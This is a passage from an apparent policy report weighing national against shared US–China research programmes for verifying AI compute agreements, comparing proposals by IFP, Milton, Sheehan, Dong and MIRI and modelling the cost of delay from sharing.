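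Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a published threshold could reveal what American agencies know about cyber attacks. But the secrecy limits how far another country could rely on the results. If the United States and China agreed to special rules for models above the American threshold, Chinese inspectors would not know where the threshold was. They could confirm that a company had submitted a model for testing, but not that the government had applied the test honestly.

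Secrecy about cyber tests shows that the US government has put its effort into building the capacity to assess American models for its own agencies. It might still share research on power meters or network taps, which need reveal much less about attack methods. Letting foreign governments join the existing programme would require different rules on access and publication, and perhaps different staff. CAISI has had trouble even with its present role. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic.

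### Cooperation among allies

The United States has also worked on AI with groups of friendly governments. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose founding members included Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. The network's members have since tested AI models together, which gives them experience in agreeing on methods and comparing results. Joint verification research would also need this experience. But no member was using these tests to try to prove to a rival that it had kept a promise.

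The Trump administration has focused more on the supply of chips and data centres. Pax Silica, an initiative led by Undersecretary of State Jacob Helberg, aims to secure the supply chain for American AI data centres. It could help with verification, because inspectors could track chips from the factory more easily if the countries that make them cooperated. However, securing a supply chain against China is a different aim, and a tracking system built for it would meet the same objections as the Chip Security Act.

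Allies can't assume that Washington will let them keep using American AI. Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, because foreign adversaries or non-state actors might get around its safeguards. It suggests that this could push other countries to consider Chinese open models, which a US order can't withdraw. Foreign governments that join an American verification programme would have to consider the same risk, unless the agreement guaranteed them continued access to the programme's tools and test results.

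The rule of 16 November shows that participation in a technical network gives little protection against trade restrictions. It requires US licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because the Commerce Department sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. Singapore was a founding member of the safety network. The US government may trust Singapore's scientists to test a model and still doubt that the country can keep chips from being diverted, so countries probably have to earn trust in verification research separately from trust on trade.

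### The United Nations, Paris and Shanghai

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and rejected global rules for AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Four days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent oversight would probably require some verification, but Guterres can't oblige any government to admit inspectors, including that of the United States, which has the leading AI companies.

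In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts and a global dialogue on AI governance. The resolution limits both to non-military matters, and the panel summarises research but has no power to inspect anything. The two bodies could help states without AI laboratories understand the risks, but they could not determine whether a data centre that also does military work is complying with an agreement, the case in which rivals would most need verification.

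The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is closer to a commitment on access. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

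OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have therefore accepted outside testing in principle, though their government has not. They may be able to invite foreign engineers to test a tool on the companies' servers, as Anthropic did with the UK AI Security Institute in the pilot described earlier. But the order on Fable 5 shows that they could not promise continued access if Washington objected. Because neither the United States nor China has joined the Call, it also does nothing directly about the distrust between these two main rivals.

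Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and it had launched in Shanghai by September 2026, according to Xiao. Some people in Washington see it as a response to Pax Silica. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called on countries to set up laws, technological monitoring and early-warning systems for AI. Such monitoring could be entirely domestic, and his call did not commit China to opening a data centre to anyone else. If the organisation took up verification research, its members would need to know whether they or China would set its aims.

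Countries without a frontier AI developer have mostly asked for a larger UN role. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, which includes Brazil, India, South Africa and Indonesia as well as China and Russia, called for AI governance centred on the United Nations. This is evidence that they want a say in the rules, though a joint statement with China and Russia may not reflect each member's priorities. The statement doesn't show that they would pay for verification research or accept foreign devices in their data centres.

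Brazil and Indonesia already have a direct interest in who controls verification research. Both signed the BRICS statement, and both are on the Commerce Department's list of places from which chips might reach China. Neither develops frontier models, but their data centres could become sites for location checks or for tools that verify a US–China agreement. They would then bear the risk of leaks and need engineers able to certify the equipment. The November rule subjects them to an American licence requirement but gives them no part in designing the checks that might one day replace it.

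Very little public funding for AI verification research has followed this diplomacy. The September texts contain no budget, and the Paris signatories set no deadline for giving testers access. But at least one government, still unnamed, funds the red team at Lucid Computing's testbed.

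## Proposals for who should run AI verification research

Governments have committed so little public money to AI verification research that none yet runs it on a significant scale. Several groups have proposed who should run it, with plans ranging from an American consortium to an international body that answers to the United States and China.

### An American consortium

The most detailed plan is the one the Institute for Progress wrote in August 2026 in response to *Pacing the Frontier*. Industry and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing advanced AI, would jointly lead an AI Verification Consortium. The consortium would decide which facts about a data centre should be checkable, and by when. It would then fund engineering teams to build the tools, and would advise American diplomats on what kinds of agreement the tools could support.

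The consortium would also provide facilities that small teams can't afford. Engineers from government, companies and non-profits could build tools and try to break them on its testbeds, using hardware that AI companies donate. The consortium would coordinate construction of a pilot data centre to show that separate tools work together at a reasonable cost. US intelligence agencies would look for ways to evade the tools.

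Outside the consortium, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would pay for complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would pay for the underlying science. IFP cites Project Vela as a precedent for the DARPA programme, though the Soviet Union and China never joined Vela's seismograph network. IFP does not estimate the cost of the whole plan. It notes that the NSF has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for a new kind of research organisation, so verification could receive some of that money without a new vote in Congress.

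Philanthropists would fund most of the prizes. Some would go to anyone who solves a well-defined problem, such as working out from a data centre's power use whether it is doing training or inference when the operator is trying to hide this. IFP bases the idea on ZPrize, an industry-funded contest for faster zero-knowledge proofs, which let a computer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. ZPrize paid out over $4 million. Average speed-ups ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and one category reached 150 times. The winners' code is open, so engineers in any country can use it. Zero-knowledge proofs are still far too slow for large AI models.

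A larger contest would give each team a small computing cluster. The teams would run real AI work and agree on mock rules, such as allowing inference but not training. They would win prizes for breaking the rules without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken them. The prizes would give teams a motive to cheat, which the warhead exercises lacked. IFP still expects a state's best attackers to do better than any contestant. It also proposes having experts look for weaknesses that a contest would probably miss, such as an employee who could be blackmailed.

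IFP considers running the consortium on philanthropic money alone, but gives three reasons for involving the US government. The leading AI companies may not work together closely without it. Officials can say which rules an international agreement would need to check. Involving them from the start would also build confidence that the technology is viable. In a footnote, IFP concedes that American involvement might lower foreign governments' confidence. It would ideally have several governments take part in the research or at least be able to see it, but thinks the urgency "likely makes setup speed more important than international buy-in".

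This trade-off applies only to some kinds of sharing. Negotiating a joint budget with China could greatly delay the consortium's first grant, but publishing a design six months after the grant would not delay it. IFP's argument therefore supports letting one government start the work, but it is a much weaker case for excluding other governments later.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests another national starting point. The United States would develop ways to check where exported chips are, who has them and what they are used for. The tools would be useful immediately for catching smugglers, and the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement. But as the H20 dispute showed, Chinese officials are already suspicious of American tracking features, and they would first encounter these tools as a way of enforcing export controls against China.

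### What the builder hopes to gain

Milton wants Britain to build the verification tools, partly to gain influence. The United States and China can rely on their leading AI models for influence, while Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands each have a company that AI chipmaking depends on, such as the Dutch firm ASML. Britain has no comparable advantage. If every AI data centre eventually needs verification equipment, the country that develops it early could gain valuable companies and a place in negotiations.

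Milton's plan would start with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewing existing projects, including the one at his own firm, and perhaps trying to disguise training as inference. This would not require funding any outside group. AISI would then set up its own verification team and make grants, possibly with philanthropists. Britain could run experiments in its AI Growth Zones, areas it has designated for data centres, and on national computers such as Isambard. Milton's precedent is a series of mock weapons inspections that Britain held at its own sensitive sites between 1988 and 1990 to find out whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets.

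Milton would bring in other governments fairly early. He wants talks on joint technical blueprints and research programmes, followed by international verification experiments in 2027 in which experts from governments and industry would attack the latest tools. He also wants verification to be a central topic at the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. He doesn't say whether China should take part in the experiments, although he points out that it signed the declaration at Britain's 2023 AI summit.

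Britain has some advantages as a builder of verification tools. It trains no frontier models and has few large data centres, so it would have less reason than the United States or China to rig a tool for its own benefit. China might still suspect it of rigging one for the United States. Britain's AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Milton cites this as a sign of British influence, but a Chinese official could see it as a sign of dependence on American companies.

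His comparison with ASML is also awkward. ASML gives the Netherlands influence because the Dutch government can withhold machines that other countries can't easily get elsewhere. But a host would be reluctant to rely on a verification tool that another country could withhold or stop updating. Britain could publish the designs and let others manufacture them, but its influence would then come mainly from its expertise. That might still get it into the negotiations.

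IFP's plan has a similar problem on a larger scale, because it combines verification research with measures to extend the American lead in AI. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing power and is about eight months ahead in model capabilities. It thinks tighter export controls and other measures could widen the computing advantage to more than a hundredfold and the capabilities lead to more than two years. It expects this to give Washington more bargaining power and more time to manage risks.

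If the United States gained a two-year lead and then proposed a freeze on training, China would be agreeing to stay two years behind, and the verification tools would help keep it there. Beijing could reject the tools for that reason even if its engineers found no flaw in them. A weaker China might instead accept terms it would refuse today, and IFP's plan depends on the lead having that effect.

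### Separate programmes that exchange lessons

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2026) proposes that the two countries work separately, an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce AI risks because doing so serves its own security, whatever the other does. They would exchange a little information about new threats and ways to test for dangerous capabilities. Officials would handle the sensitive subjects, and unofficial dialogues could cover the rest.

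Sheehan would decide what to share by whether it adds much more to safety than to capability. For example, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. He doesn't expect the talks to create trust. An American official can't take a Chinese official's word that China tests for a particular risk, but can usually tell during a long conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about that risk.

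Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adopts Sheehan's framework and suggests exchanges on testing protocols, red-teaming and methods of keeping models under control. IFP's recommendation for China is also close to Sheehan's framework. The two governments would discuss which verification technologies to use and whether to inspect each other or rely on a third party, and each would then use the answers in its domestic research. They would also try to agree on guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. IFP cites as a precedent the safety commitments that American and Chinese companies signed in Seoul in 2024.

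Sheehan and IFP differ on bargaining. Sheehan insists that the dialogue must not become a place where China trades more safety for looser chip controls, because a government that takes up safety as a half-hearted concession won't do it well. This makes sense for research on making models safe, which depends on sustained effort, but less sense for verification. A host only has to leave a power meter alone, whether or not it cares about the meter's purpose, and governments have often accepted inspections in return for something else.

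Sheehan writes about AI safety in general and doesn't propose a verification programme. Parallel work would suit some verification tools well. The United States and China could each build a power meter and use it on the same cable, but they would first need to agree on what the meters should measure and how to resolve differences between the readings. Two programmes that only exchanged lessons might produce meters whose readings couldn't be compared. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that his approach may not be enough, in which case governments would have to adapt quickly.

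### Designing tools together

Some Chinese researchers want more than an exchange of lessons. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that verification must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Dong, who works at the same Tsinghua University centre as Xiao, complains that US institutions write most of the safety standards for products that US companies make. Beijing can't separate these standards from the companies' interests, and Washington gets little reassurance from a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider can check.

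Dong proposes that scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere decide together which capabilities to test and what evidence to require before a model's release. They would also work out how outsiders could run checks without seeing model weights or trade secrets. Third parties would repeat the tests, and tamper-evident records would show which model ran and what it did. Dong doesn't say who would pay the scientists or what would happen if their governments objected.

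Some parts of the proposal would be easier to cooperate on than others. Tamper-evident records involve few secrets about how to build a better model, but tests of whether a model can write attack code are riskier to share, for the reasons given in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* A joint programme could start with the records and leave the tests until later.

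Dong also thinks governments are wrong to try to build trust before cooperating, since Cold War arms control went ahead without it. The record partly supports this. Joint research such as the NRDC's seismic project began without warm relations, but agreements mostly had to wait until relations improved.

Scientists from China and the West had already called for this kind of work in 2024, at a three-day meeting in Venice. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), hosted by the non-profit Safe AI Forum. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have each won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The participants agreed on three proposals, according to the organisers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*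 (2024) proposes that states prepare for AI emergencies, set up a framework for assuring safety and encourage independent verification research.

Research can be independent of AI companies without being shared between governments. A university laboratory could take no money from AI companies and still depend on one government for its budget and permission to publish. China might find such a laboratory more credible than CAISI but would still have no right to test the laboratory's tools.

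On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen summit, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers. It examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. The inference-only rule is one such claim. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and consider how to advance "mutually trusted R&D".

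That phrase doesn't specify who is in charge. Both countries might trust a joint laboratory, or an American one that let Chinese engineers attack its tools. Shih and colleagues think that finding an arrangement both sides accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a runner-up in a 2026 essay contest, argues that research cooperation on AI governance intensified while cooperation on policy broke down. Shih and colleagues' paper fits that pattern, though writing a paper together is a much smaller step than letting a rival's engineers take apart a network tap.

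### A research body under two vetoes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed the most detailed plan for shared control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. The council would oversee a technical body, which would lead research on better ways to monitor chips. Other countries would have to support the research. The council's members would fund the technical body and decide how to divide the cost.

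The council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues keep the council small because an agreement is easier to change when fewer governments have to approve. But two governments can still block each other. If the technical body developed a tap that could detect hidden training, a country hiding such training could try to stop the tap's use.

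As a partial remedy, the draft requires owners to switch off chips if the technical body decides that its methods can't show what those chips are doing. A country that obstructed a better tap could therefore lose the use of its own data centres. But the veto appears to cover the switch-off order too, which would weaken an otherwise strong incentive to cooperate. The other country could respond by leaving the agreement, but that is a much bigger step than replacing a tap.

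The treaty would also restrict research that could undermine verification, including training methods designed to avoid the treaty's limits. This could hinder the red teams that test verification tools, because they have to invent ways to hide training, and a successful team would produce knowledge that the treaty is meant to suppress. The technical body could permit such work under supervision, but the two governments would then have to agree on who may do it, and each would probably want its own red team.

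Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They also don't expect the United States and China to rely on the technical body alone, and their treaty would let each keep checking the other independently. Even their version of shared research would therefore leave room for national programmes.

### How the plans compare

| Plan | Who leads | Who pays | Who sees designs and test results | When rivals join |
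|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | CAISI and US industry | Philanthropists, companies and US agencies | Mainly the consortium's partners; no general rule on publication | Talks with China can start now; no right to join the research |
| Milton | Britain, through AISI | Britain, perhaps with philanthropists | The public during early development; state specialists for red-teaming | Joint experiments in 2027, with no list of countries |
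| Sheehan | Each government at home | Each government | The other side, for selected safety methods | Exchanges now; binding agreements only if they become possible |
| Dong | Scientists from several countries | Not specified | Third parties, who can repeat the tests | From the design stage |
| Scher and colleagues | National programmes first, then a technical body under the US–China council | Each government first, then the council's members | Left to an annex | Joint tests during negotiations; shared control under the treaty |

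The plans are not fully independent, because so few people work in the field. IFP thanks Milton for his comments, and two of the people who wrote the Safe AI Forum paper also worked on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Most of the plans favour some exchange with China, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their writers had reached the idea separately.

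The plans give quite different roles to countries other than the two rivals. IFP would have the international network of AI institutes, whose ten members include Britain, Japan and Kenya, work with China's counterpart on verification techniques. The network and its Chinese counterpart would set best practices, then encourage other countries to adopt them. Brazil and Indonesia are not members, so they would be asked to accept tools they had no part in choosing. Under the MIRI draft, the council would decide which other countries could join its discussions. Those countries could propose amendments, which the council could ignore.

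### Refusal, delay and leaks

Supporters of shared research can object that a national programme may produce tools that no other country will accept. IFP acknowledges this risk in a footnote but does not estimate it. If China refused an American tap after several years of work, the programme would have quickly built something that couldn't do its main job. American engineers could redesign it, but they would only be starting the slow work of reaching agreement with China after most of the money had been spent.

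IFP reasonably replies that the tools would be useful even without China, because American companies could use them to check one another. For example, the companies might all agree not to train models on data about making viruses more dangerous, if excluding it proved effective. No company would want to be the only one excluding the data, and verification would let each confirm that the others had complied. A tool that worked among competing American companies would also have a track record that foreign governments could examine. However, it would not have been tested against a foreign intelligence service, and companies subject to the same courts can accept weaker assurance than rival states can.

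Supporters of national research can object that shared programmes may stall. Asia Society warns that any US–China discussion of AI safety is vulnerable to concerns about intent, access and security while the two countries compete over chips, military uses and talent. A joint laboratory would depend on visas, export licences and funding from both governments. Either could stop the work by withholding any of these, perhaps over a trade dispute unrelated to AI.

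A government might even want the work to stall, so that it could point to the joint programme as proof of its good intentions while its companies kept building more capable models. Critics accused the United States of something similar in the 1980s with CORRTEX, its method of measuring declared nuclear tests. Shared research does not by itself oblige anyone to slow down, so the leader in AI would lose little by taking part. The danger is that governments put off other measures, such as satellite monitoring or domestic rules, because they expect the joint programme to succeed. Running those measures at the same time would remove much of the benefit of stalling.

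*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could guide people who want to evade it, which is a problem for both national and joint programmes. A national programme that publishes its designs gives this guidance to everyone, while a joint programme that restricts access still gives it to engineers from the government most likely to use it. Secrecy would help only until the rival found the same weaknesses. A design that depends on the host's ignorance is a poor one anyway, because a host can study a tap on its own cables for years.

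### When to let a rival in

Most of these plans combine national and shared work, and they differ mainly in when countries start working together. Scher and colleagues describe one possible sequence, in which governments begin verification research now while the United States and China start exchanging information about their AI systems. The two countries jointly test ways to monitor chips only when they are negotiating limits, and other countries invest in shared research facilities at about the same time. The technical body takes over once the treaty is in force.

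That order keeps early work simple, but the rival doesn't get a close look at the tools until they are hard to change. Early design choices matter most for authentication, as Kouzes and colleagues argued about nuclear instruments. If Chinese engineers explained at the start that Beijing would never accept a tap with an American processor, the designers could leave the processor out, but if the objection came up during treaty negotiations, they might have to begin again.

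IFP's proposed talks with China could provide this information early, without either side having to export a chip or admit an engineer to a laboratory. American officials could ask what a Chinese host would need to examine, which parts it would want to make itself and who should control updates. Chinese officials might answer dishonestly, or ask for features that made cheating easier, but American engineers could judge each request on its merits. However, IFP doesn't connect the talks to the consortium's design schedule, so the answers could come after the prototypes are built.

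Testing is a second stage at which other countries could join the work. IFP's contest and Milton's experiments could both include Chinese teams, which neither plan rules out. The teams would need access to suitable hardware, and the organisers would have to decide in advance who could see the results. IFP also wants US intelligence agencies to test the pilot data centre by attacking it. Those agencies would probably keep some of what they learned secret, which would give China good reason to insist on attacking the data centre too.

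One government could open the design and testing stages to a rival without a shared budget or a two-country council. It could still choose the staff and pay for the work, as IFP wants, while the rival could object before the design was final and test the result by attacking it. A short written agreement on access to designs, test results and repairs would give the rival more reliable access than an invitation that the lead government could withdraw. The two governments could negotiate this agreement while the first prototypes were being built.

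## Forecasts and lead times: what sharing costs and buys

Designing and testing verification tools with a rival will probably take extra time. How much that matters depends on how long the tools would take to develop anyway and how soon governments will want to use them.

### How long the tools need

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues compared what states could already verify with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could within a few years if they made that effort. States also could not yet detect and respond to emergencies involving AI computing, but might be able to after five years. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, verification would improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

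Lead times vary a lot between tools. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could limit the data links between groups of chips in under two years, and add a secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing servers in one to three. Building stronger security into new chips would take two to five years, including the time for those chips to make up most of the world's stock. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a longer estimate for mechanisms inside chips, with 18 months to four years of development and then another four years before enough chips have them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, allows one to two years for the verification technology in its "Plan A", a US–China agreement to slow AI down, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

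These estimates are less independent than they look. Scher also worked on Harack and colleagues' report, as did Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the 2024 study behind the figures in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. All the estimates are judgements by people who want the tools to exist, and nobody has yet finished a comparable tool to check the estimates against.

The forecasts also assume a serious effort to develop the technology. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure processors that monitor AI chips, and a further $2–10 million expected for a broader group of hardware mechanisms. In the summer of 2026, Amodo was still building its pilot on a single rack. The "few years" that Harack and colleagues had in mind have therefore hardly begun. In April 2026, Harack still expected a robust system to need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

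### How soon governments may want them

Forecasts of when AI will become powerful enough to need an agreement range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they predict different events. IFP collected the company leaders' statements and an estimate by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. The other dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

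| Who made the forecast | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | OpenAI has a "true automated researcher" | By March 2028, as a company goal |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | One generation of AI builds the next by itself | Perhaps 2027 or early 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | The leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Mid-2027 to early 2028 |
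| METR | AI can do over 99% of AI research tasks | 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) |
| AI experts | The same | 2050 (median) |

Altman and Amodei know more than outsiders about their companies' progress, but they have commercial reasons to sound confident. Kokotajlo gets his dates by extrapolating current trends and assuming that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Another contributor to the same update puts the chance of his milestone at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

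The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much harder milestone. A commercial AI system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, while costing no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The 2050 date is conditional on that agreement. The date is a poor guide to when verification will matter, because AI could automate AI research long before it could do every lawyer's and accountant's job.

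The panel may also have been too cautious about the near term. In the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours.

Forecasters also change their minds quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a group of them. Nearly all who revised their dates in 2025 moved them later, but all who revised them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. A government that planned its research around either year's consensus might have had to change the plan within months.

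These forecasts don't cover when governments will want an agreement. Governments might want limits well before AI research is fully automated, or only after an accident. Automation also might not speed up AI progress much. According to IFP, Anthropic's tests showed faster progress with its Mythos models, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

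### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that an agreement is possible today but that the chance of one shrinks at a steady yearly rate, λ. After *T* years, a fraction exp(−λ*T*) of the chance is left. If *a* is the probability that rivals accept the finished tools, a research programme that takes *T* years has a value of

*a* × exp(−λ*T*).

The numbers below are invented. The shared programme takes a year longer, but rivals are twice as likely to accept its tools.

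| Programme | Chance of acceptance | Years to readiness | Value if λ = 0.5 | Value if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.142 | 0.067 |
| Shared | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.172 | 0.049 |

At λ = 0.5, about 39% of the remaining chance disappears each year and the shared programme is better. At λ = 1, about 63% disappears each year and the national programme is better. The two programmes break even at λ = ln 2 (about 0.69), where the chance halves every year, so doubling the probability of acceptance exactly makes up for a year's delay.

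The total time to readiness has no effect on which programme is better. If both took three years longer, both values would fall by the same proportion. Only the extra delay from sharing matters, and sharing is worthwhile as long as that delay is shorter than

ln(*a* for sharing / *a* for national control) / λ.

With a constant λ, the chance of agreement lasts 1/λ years on average. This makes it possible to try out some of the forecast dates, counting from December 2026:

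| Average date at which the chance ends | λ | Longest worthwhile delay if sharing doubles acceptance | The same if sharing raises acceptance by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 0.77 | 11 months | 6 months |
| Early 2032 | 0.20 | 3.5 years | 2 years |
| Early 2036 | 0.11 | 6.2 years | 3.6 years |

March 2028 is Altman's target. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the other two dates as pessimistic and optimistic limits for how long a few companies will dominate advanced chipmaking. Their dominance makes it easier to require new features in chips. None of the three dates is really a forecast of when an agreement becomes impossible, but they show how much the acceptable delay depends on when someone expects the chance for one to end. It should be only a few months if they expect that around 2028, but can be years if they expect the chance to last into the 2030s.

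### Evidence and guesses

The national programme's 1.5 years is the best-supported input, but even that is optimistic. It fits Plan A's estimate and the faster of Scher and Thiergart's estimates, but it is too short for new chips and probably for the full system that Harack and colleagues describe.

The extra year for sharing is a guess, since none of the estimates compares a national programme with a shared one. Past efforts don't narrow the range much, because they took from six weeks to about thirteen years to reach a first joint test.

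The acceptance figures rest on even less evidence. Nobody has published a Chinese official's answer on which tools Beijing would accept. The theory and the case histories suggest that rights to examine and test a tool make acceptance more likely, but not that they double its probability. If sharing raised acceptance only from 0.3 to 0.4, a one-year delay would be worthwhile only if λ were below about 0.29.

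There is some evidence about why λ is above zero, but little about its size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists three trends that make verification harder: developers need less computing power for the same result, they are learning to train models across distant sites, and more countries are becoming able to make advanced chips. The model INTELLECT-1 was trained on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes, so training of this kind may be harder to recognise from network traffic. Plan A assumes about ten years before countries can build up computing power that nobody can track. These trends threaten the tools more than the politics, and they affect some tools more than others. The spread of chipmaking, for example, doesn't affect a power meter in an existing data centre.

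A constant λ is also a questionable assumption. If the chance of agreement ended suddenly on a known date, total time would matter after all. A national programme that started in December 2026 would finish in mid-2028, and a shared one in mid-2029. The national programme would be better only if the chance ended between those dates. If it ended earlier, neither programme would be ready in time. If it ended later, both would be ready, and the shared programme would be worth twice as much.

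The chance might also grow. Baker and colleagues point out that the September 11 attacks and the Cuban missile crisis brought fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals, and think an AI disaster or near miss could do the same. Suppose one year-long political opening will begin at a random time in the next five years. The national programme would be ready for 90% of the possible openings and the shared one for 70%. Multiplying by the acceptance figures gives 0.27 for the national programme and 0.42 for the shared one. A government that expects the opportunity to come later has much less reason to hurry than one that thinks it is disappearing.

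### Sharing could save time or lose years

The example assumes that sharing slows the work, but a field with perhaps 15 full-time engineers might go faster with help from abroad. If pooling staff let a shared programme finish in one year, its value would be 0.364 at λ = 0.5 and 0.221 at λ = 1. It would be worth more than the national programme at any rate of decay. Pooling staff would require the engineers to have access to the same hardware, which export controls could prevent.

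AI may shorten the work for everyone. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI already doubles the speed of software engineers at the leading companies. Verification researchers could get similar help with code, but they would still have to manufacture taps, install them and persuade two governments to approve them. As the engineering gets faster, negotiation could take up more of the total time, so the delay from sharing would matter relatively more.

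The delay could also be much longer than planned. The partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, include the United States, China and Russia. They signed their agreement in 2006 and expected to start the machine about ten years later. In 2024 the project's managers moved the start of research operations to 2034, about 28 years after the agreement, although they planned to begin with a more complete machine. If the shared programme in the example overran by the same factor, it would take seven years instead of 2.5, and at λ = 0.5 its value would fall from 0.172 to 0.018.

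A fusion reactor is far harder to build than a network tap, so ITER is an extreme comparison, and one country working alone might have been very late too. But the way the partners divided the work is relevant. Each contributes major components from its own industry, partly to learn how to make them, so a fault or delay in one country can hold up the rest. If each country built its own meter or tap, they would avoid much of this because neither would have to wait for the other's factory.

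### Inspections can stand in for missing tools

Governments might not have to wait for any of these tools. Scher and Thiergart see physical inspections as a substitute for missing technology, and those could begin as soon as a host let inspectors into its data centres.

More access could also make a simple tool work better. A detector that learned to recognise AI training using data from one country's data centres may fail on another country's chips and models. Scher and Thiergart suggest briefly showing inspectors the code on some of the host's machines while meters record power use and network traffic. The inspectors would then have readings from a known, permitted job, and could later check that the machines still matched them without seeing the code again. To protect the host's secrets, the inspectors might have to live on site for a time and have little contact with home. If AI was advancing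 quickly, what they had learned might be out of date within months or a couple of years.

Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, which need relatively little preparation. Financial audits and common sense can also help. An AI company that claimed to be spending $1 billion on computing for weather simulations would deserve a closer look. An international inspectorate might take longer to set up than direct checks by the two rivals, and it would lack a major state's intelligence services. As a compromise, a national office could hire foreign citizens to conduct the interviews.

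These methods would make an early agreement cruder and more intrusive. IFP expects a reliable agreement today would need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns, and worries that without better tools, pacing AI could mean pausing it. Governments willing to accept a brief pause may refuse to extend it until engineers finish a tap. Hosts may also refuse inspectors for the security reasons Coe and Vaynman identified.

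Still, a temporary agreement could preserve the chance of a better one. If such an agreement cut λ from 1 to 0.5, the shared programme in the example would overtake the national one. Having inspectors available therefore weakens the argument that urgency requires one government to work alone, provided the host will admit them.

### Starting alone and opening later

A government could also start a national programme now and bring its rival in later. Suppose it finishes a tool after 1.5 years and the rival accepts it with probability 0.3. If the rival refuses, the two redesign the tool together, which raises the total chance of acceptance to 0.6. If the redesign takes *r* years, the value is

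0.3 exp(−1.5λ) + 0.3 exp(−(1.5 + *r*)λ).

With a one-year redesign, this comes to 0.228 at λ = 0.5 and 0.092 at λ = 1, better than either original programme. Even if the redesign took 2.5 years, the length of the whole shared programme, the values would be 0.182 and 0.072, still slightly better than the alternatives.

The result depends on the generous assumption that a rival that refused the first tool will judge the second as favourably as if it had been involved from the beginning. It might instead see the redesign as an attempt to rescue a bad American product. The government that paid for the first version may also resist changing it, particularly if companies have begun installing it. If the rival's refusal were final, the second term would disappear and the value would fall back to that of the national programme.

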